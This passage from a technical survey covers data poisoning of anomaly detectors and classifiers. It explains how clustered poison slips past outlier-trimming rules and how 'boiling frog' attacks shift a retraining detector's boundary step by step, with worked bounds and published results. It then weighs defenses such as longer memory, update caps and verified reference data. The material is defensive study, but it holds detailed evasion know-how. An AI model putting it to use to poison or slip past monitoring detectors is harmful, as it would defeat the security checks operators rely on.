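| Loss | those that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly | a tight group pulls the classifier toward itself |
| Main directions | those outside the few directions that explain most of the data | a tight group can become one of those directions |
| Nearest neighbors | those far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | the copies are one another's neighbors |

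The last three rules can miss odd points that cluster together. A single odd point is far from everything else, but six copies in the same place each have five neighbors at a distance of zero. Fitting one odd point reduces a classifier's training loss only slightly, while fitting 50 nearly identical ones reduces it much more. Once the classifier has fitted them, their loss is low, and the loss rule removes other points instead.

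Clustering the poison does not get it past the first two rules, because a small amount of poison barely moves the class averages. Against these rules, the attacker solves an optimization problem to find the most harmful points within the allowed region. Koh and colleagues also prove that, for two common kinds of classifier and a fixed allowed region of a suitable shape, copies of two distinct points (one in each class) can do as much damage as poison with more distinct points. The attacker can therefore cluster the poison without weakening it. Removing exact duplicates would not help much, because the attacker can make every copy different by adding a little random noise.

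The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The classifier's error still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever of the five rules the defender used. The defender removed more data than the attacker had added, so the main problem was how the rules ranked the points, not how many they removed.

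One version of the attack raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from about 1% to 8% but had almost no effect on handwritten digits, whose classes are easy to separate. The researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which a real attacker would rarely have.

Another version of the attack is a more direct problem for trimming. The attacker first chooses a bad classifier that still fits the training data fairly well, then adds points that fit this classifier and cause the defender's training to produce it. These points have low loss by design, so repeatedly dropping the items with the highest loss would tend to leave them in.

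It is easier for an attacker to make an anomaly detector miss an attack than to raise a classifier's overall error. The detector only has to accept that one attack, and copies of it already form a cluster.

The best defenses since 2018 do not judge each item by how unusual it looks. The filter by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, which predates these attacks, looks for directions in which many points deviate together, so it can detect coordination that the five rules miss. Voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data has proven guarantees against any kind of poison, provided that it reaches few enough parts. Both methods protect only within limits, and neither shows that a trimmed detector's final training data is clean.

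The newer cleaning methods probably remain vulnerable to clusters of similar defects. In the method by Safarov and colleagues, each store holds a random 10% of the patches. About 90% of the stores lack a defect that appears once, but only about 12% lack one that appears in 20 nearly identical images, and 0.5% lack one that appears in 50. The defect's average distance then falls to about the level of a normal patch. Such clusters can arise without an attacker, for example when a worn tool scratches every part in the same place.

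Bopeto has a similar weakness. Identical items have identical reconstructions in every round, so they get identical scores. An isolation forest finds values that have few others nearby, so each additional copy of an attack makes the whole group harder to isolate.

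## Moving the boundary a little at each retraining

Poison that passes a fixed cleaning rule has to stay within that rule's limits, but when a detector retrains regularly, the attacker can also move the limits. The attacker sends an item just inside the boundary of what the detector accepts, and at the next retraining that item shifts the boundary slightly outward. The next item can then lie a little further out, and after enough rounds the boundary includes the attack itself. The poison changes from round to round, and the early items may look little like the attack. This differs from repeating identical packets in every time slice, which trains the detector on the attack directly.

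### The boiling frog attack

Security researchers call this a boiling frog attack, after the popular story that a frog will stay in a pot of water if the heat rises slowly enough. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested it on traffic from Abilene, a research network with 12 main sites. The detector used principal component analysis to find the four main directions in which traffic volumes normally vary and flagged measurements far from them. The attacker had taken over one site and planned a denial-of-service attack along a particular route. Adding junk traffic to that route beforehand turned the detector's four directions toward it.

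After clean training, the detector missed 4% of the attacks. When the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the route's links for one week, the detector missed 24%. When the attacker increased the volume by only 5% a week for three weeks, the attack had a 50% chance of getting through. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), the slower method lets the attacker inject much less traffic in return for a moderately longer wait.

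In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues applied the idea to network coordinate systems. These systems give each computer a position on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two computers predicts how long messages take to travel between them. Each computer regularly asks others for their positions, measures the delay to them and adjusts its own position. To keep out false reports, a filter based on the Mahalanobis distance discards updates that differ too much from earlier ones.

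The attackers first reported a position 2 milliseconds from the victim's own. Each time the victim asked again, the attackers moved the reported position another 2 milliseconds toward a distant target. The filter accepted these slightly false reports and added each one to the history it used to evaluate the next.

Chan-Tin and colleagues ran the attack on about 400 computers in PlanetLab, a research network. With no attackers, the median error in the predicted delays was 11%. With 5% of the computers hostile, it rose to 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours. The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with another run, in which 2-millisecond steps had no visible effect for four hours even with 11% of the computers hostile. The early damage may therefore have been slower. Steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds began to work after two hours. Steps of 50 or 100 milliseconds did less damage in the end,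 and steps of 250 milliseconds failed.

### A center that follows the attacker

A simple model shows how much patience the attacker needs. Suppose a detector accepts any item within a distance r of its center c. After accepting an item x, it updates the center:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

where n is the number of items in its memory. The attacker places each item exactly at the edge, on the side nearest the attack, so x − c = r and the center moves by r/n. An attack six radii from the original center gets through once the center has moved five radii. That takes 5n items, or 5,000 if n is 1,000.

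If the detector keeps all its data, each new item counts for less than the one before. The shifts are r/(n + 1), r/(n + 2) and so on, and after m items they add up to about

r · ln((n + m)/n)

| Distance to move the center | Items needed, fixed memory of 1,000 | Items needed, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,400 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,000 |
| 10 radii | 10,000 | 22 million |

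*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves both results and shows that no other placement of the poison moves the center faster. The defender faces a tradeoff, because a detector that never discards old data also adapts very slowly to legitimate change.

A detector with a fixed memory also needs a rule for which items to drop. The formula above removes a point equal to the current average. Dropping a random item gives the same result on average. Dropping the oldest item helps the attacker, because the oldest items lie behind the moving center. By the same arithmetic, the attacker then needs only about 2,700 items to move the center five radii.

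Kloft and Laskov also examined a rule that drops whichever stored item is closest to the new one. This keeps the stored items varied and preserves genuine ones far from the poison. In their simulations, however, the center still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when each item had more measurements. With many measurements, the rule was less secure than simple averaging.

### How genuine traffic holds the center back

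In the calculation so far, every new item comes from the attacker. On a real server, genuine items keep arriving around the original center and pull it back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new items, and D the distance the center has moved, measured in radii. An average round of updates pushes the center outward in proportion to ν and pulls it back in proportion to (1 − ν)D. The two balance when

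D = ν / (1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the center by 0.053 radii on average, and one who controls 20% can move it by 0.25. Moving it five radii would take 83% of the traffic. The limit does not depend on n, so a longer memory delays the attack but does not reduce the damage it can eventually do.

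However, this limit assumes that the detector accepts every genuine item. As the center moves, genuine items on the far side start to fall outside the boundary. If the detector leaves them out of its updates, they no longer pull the center back. If genuine readings are spread evenly over the whole accepted range of a single measurement, an attacker with 10% of the traffic can then move the center by about 0.25 radii instead of 0.11. With more than 20%, the remaining genuine readings can't stop the center, which eventually moves so far that the detector accepts none of them.

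An attack that gets this far also produces many false alarms. In the example with 10% poison, the detector would end up flagging about 13% of genuine readings. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose halting updates and reloading a safe earlier model when the false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The expected shift then cannot exceed

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With 5% poison and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 for a detector that accepts all genuine items. The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false positive rate before applying an update, so one suggestion is to hold back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to measure the rate.

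Both proofs assume that genuine traffic keeps the same distribution throughout. This is a serious limitation, since concept drift is the reason for updating the detector at all.

### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 genuine web requests recorded at the research institute Fraunhofer FIRST and on 20 types of attack. They represented each request by its 3-grams. After finding the ideal poison, the attacker still had to turn it into a valid request. Kloft and Laskov built the poison by joining pieces of genuine requests, and proposed putting it in the body of a request type that normally has no body, where the server should ignore it. The resulting requests could be conspicuously long.

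When the detector held 250 items in memory and received only poison, the attacker never had to send more than about 88 items, 35% of the memory, to get an attack accepted. These attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, much closer to normal than in the six-radius example.

When genuine traffic also arrived, the attacker needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the total, depending on the attack. To check the formula, the researchers simulated an attack on a flaw in the WebDAV feature of Microsoft's web server, for which the formula predicted 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. This closely matches the prediction, but the researchers tested only one attack on one small collection of requests.

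The same shares would require very different numbers of packets on the Columbia servers described earlier. On www1, which handled about 23,000 packets every three hours, the attacker would have to add between 1,300 and 4,100 packets every three hours. On the quiet lists server, fewer than 150 would be enough even for the hardest attack. An attacker could also concentrate the poison at night, when there is little genuine traffic to pull the center back. The formula assumes a constant share, so it can't be relied on in that case if the memory covers only a few hours.

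Even so, a detector based on averages is far harder to poison slowly than Anagram, which can learn a whole attack from a few packets that each hide a piece of it.

### When errors add up

A robust estimator limits the error of a single fit roughly in proportion to the share of poison. Whether the errors of repeated fits add up depends on how much of the old error carries over to the next model. Let e be the error before a retraining, a the share of it that carries over, and b the new error that the attacker can add. Then

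new error = a·e + b

Each retraining carries over a fraction a of the previous error and adds a new error b. If a is less than 1, the total error settles at b/(1 − a). If a is 1, it grows by b at every retraining. For example, 5% poison can cause an unavoidable error of 0.066 standard deviations in one fit. If nothing carries over, the error stays at 0.066 however often the operator retrains. If 90% carries over, it approaches 0.66. If all of it carries over, a year of weekly retraining adds up to 3.4 standard deviations.

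The value of a depends mainly on whether the old model selects the new training data. Suppose genuine readings follow a bell curve and the detector retrains only on readings within three standard deviations of its center. If the center is slightly wrong, the average of the genuine readings it accepts is off by about 3% of that error. With a limit of one standard deviation, the average is off by about 71% of the error, because the detector rejects many of the genuine readings that would have corrected it. A stricter filter limits how far each of the attacker's items can be from the center, but it also makes old errors last longer.

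The estimated spread can drift as well as the center. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and the detector accepts any reading within three estimated standard deviations of the center. Before each retraining, the attacker places equal amounts of poison at both edges of that range. The table compares the ordinary estimate of the standard deviation with one based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), and leaves out the few genuine readings outside the limits.

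| Share of poison | Standard deviation after 1 retraining | After 10 | After 20 | MAD estimate after any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.34 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.13 |
| 15% | 1.48 | 8.2 | 37 | 1.22 |

With 5% poison the ordinary estimate soon settles, but above about 11% it grows without limit. The MAD estimate does not grow, because it depends on how many readings are far out, not how far out they are. A robust estimator can therefore stop errors from adding up, as long as the genuine readings stay in the training data.

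The next table applies this to different ways of retraining and shows how well established each conclusion is.

| Data used for the next fit | Old error that carries over | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Only poison, added to a fixed memory | all | Kloft and Laskov's proof and tests |
| Items the old model accepted, including nearly all genuine ones | part, so the error settles | their proof for a moving center, and one simulated attack |
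| Items the old model accepted, with many genuine ones missing | most or all | calculation only |
| All new data, with a robust fit that ignores the old model | none | proofs for single fits, if the share of poison stays low enough each time |
| All packets from 25 rolling slices, cleaned by a micro-model vote | none through the old sanitized model, though poison stays for up to 25 updates | reasoning from the procedure |

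Trimming can also carry errors forward if the operator uses the trimmed model to screen the next batch. The operator can avoid this by storing the rejected items and adding them back to the data for each new fit. But this also brings back any ordinary attacks that were rejected, so the new fit has to be robust enough to exclude them.

Tests on industrial data suggest that slow poisoning can be difficult. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked an autoencoder that periodically retrained on new data that had raised no alert. The attacker controlled sensor readings and knew everything about the detector and its retraining schedule, but the plant's controller received the same false readings as the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai generated poison with two methods, interpolation and an optimization that accounts for how the poison changes the trained model.

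On artificial data, attacks succeeded only for a small set of types and sizes. On recordings from the SWaT water-treatment plant, the detector resisted all ten attacks that fit the study's scenario. This may be because an autoencoder learns how sensors vary together, so poison that moves one reading may conflict with the others. These results are encouraging for physical systems, but they cover only two methods of producing poison, and a better method might succeed.

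Detectors for network traffic may differ in the same way. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* describes a retraining loop in which attacks that the detector misses enter the next training set. An autoencoder withstood this contamination better than a detector based on principal component analysis.

### Slower updates and limits on change

The simplest countermeasure is a longer memory. If n increases from 1,000 to 10,000, an attacker who supplies all the new items needs 50,000 of them to move the center five radii. But legitimate changes also take ten times as long to learn. After normal behavior shifts, the center takes about 690 items to move half the distance with the shorter memory and 6,900 with the longer one. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) describe an industrial detector that drift made useless until its operators retrained it.

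An operator can also cap how far the model may move at each update. With a cap of 0.1 radii a week, an attacker needs at least 50 weeks to move the center five radii, whatever data they send. The cap slows the attack but doesn't limit how far the center can eventually move. It also means the detector needs at least five weeks to learn a legitimate shift of half a radius, and it may raise false alarms throughout.

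Guidance from an open-source project, Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, suggests raising an alert when a key feature of the baseline shifts by more than, say, 20%. It also suggests freezing updates when the drift looks abnormal and asking an analyst to approve large changes. It gives no test results for these rules. A 20% limit would probably have missed the attack by Rubinstein and colleagues, in which the volume rose by 5% a week and about 16% in total.

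Comparing each new model with a much older one can reveal slow movement that weekly checks miss. If an attacker moves the center 0.09 radii a week, each step stays under a cap of 0.1, but after ten weeks the center is 0.9 radii from where it began. The operator could refuse any model whose center is more than half a radius from the old model's until someone investigates. This limits the total shift while the old model remains the reference. But the old model has to date from before the attack, and each time the operator replaces it, the attacker can move the center up to another half radius.

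The comparison also can't show whether an attack or legitimate drift moved the model, so an operator who blocks every large change will keep an outdated model while waiting for an explanation. With little extra work, the operator could also run each new model on stored examples of known attacks and reject it if it no longer flags them. This would not slow adaptation much, but it would protect only against attacks similar to the stored ones.

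Kloft and Laskov's rule of halting updates when false alarms rise has the same drawback. The static model flagged about 7% of packets in the www1 traffic recorded months later, so a limit of 0.5% would have stopped updates just when the detector most needed them. An attacker might also be able to cause a halt by sending harmless but odd requests, since the operator can't easily tell the resulting alerts from ordinary false alarms.

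### Reference data that somebody has checked

Verified data can anchor a model because the operator can include it in every fit, even if the current model would reject it. If verified normal items make up 20% of each update and the attacker supplies the rest, the formula ν/(1 − ν) gives a limit of four radii. Without the verified items, there would be no limit. Any genuine traffic in the update lowers the limit.

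The reference has to constrain the model's position, not just the size of each step. Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, in an extended version of *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, tested a network coordinate system in which 8% of the computers were trusted. The trusted computers set the parameters of a filter that the others used to judge updates. The attackers still split the network into two groups that drifted apart, because each false update was small enough to pass. The median error hardly changed, even with 20% hostile computers, so an operator who watched only that figure would have missed the attack.

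The attack also defeated Veracity, a system in which seven witnesses check each reported position and at least four must find its error acceptable. The witnesses tolerated small errors, and the attackers kept each lie within that tolerance. Adding more honest witnesses with the same tolerance would not solve this problem.

Verified data is also less reliable than its name suggests. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study of five defenses that rely on a clean reference set, in which the defenses' performance collapsed once less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One defense did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that the attacker had altered subtly without changing the labels.

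Han and colleagues' own method uses a small set of examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. It trains a neural network on a separate image collection to place similar images close together. It then compares each training image with the verified examples, giving more weight to the most similar ones, and removes the image if the poisoned examples receive at least half the weight.

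They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, using three methods to create 500 poisoned images aimed at a single target. Given 20 clean examples, two from each class, and two poisoned ones, it found at least 480 of the 500 on average in every setting. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed no more than 2% of the dataset. It worked less well against attacks that use a hidden trigger, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, compared with about 90% or more without a defense.

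An anomaly detector could make only limited use of this method because somebody has to find and confirm two examples of the attack before the method can find the rest. An operator facing slow poison may not know there is an attack. The tests also used a fixed collection of labeled images, not the changing data on which a detector retrains. Gradual poison may change so much over time that early examples are of little help later.

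For a detector that keeps retraining, the main burden is checking new data. Reference items from last year pull the model toward last year's behavior, so the operator has to replace them as normal activity changes. At ten seconds per packet, checking 1,000 packets takes nearly three hours each time, and subtle poison needs closer inspection than ten seconds allows. If the operator waits for these checks before each update, the detector can adapt only as fast as people can check the data.
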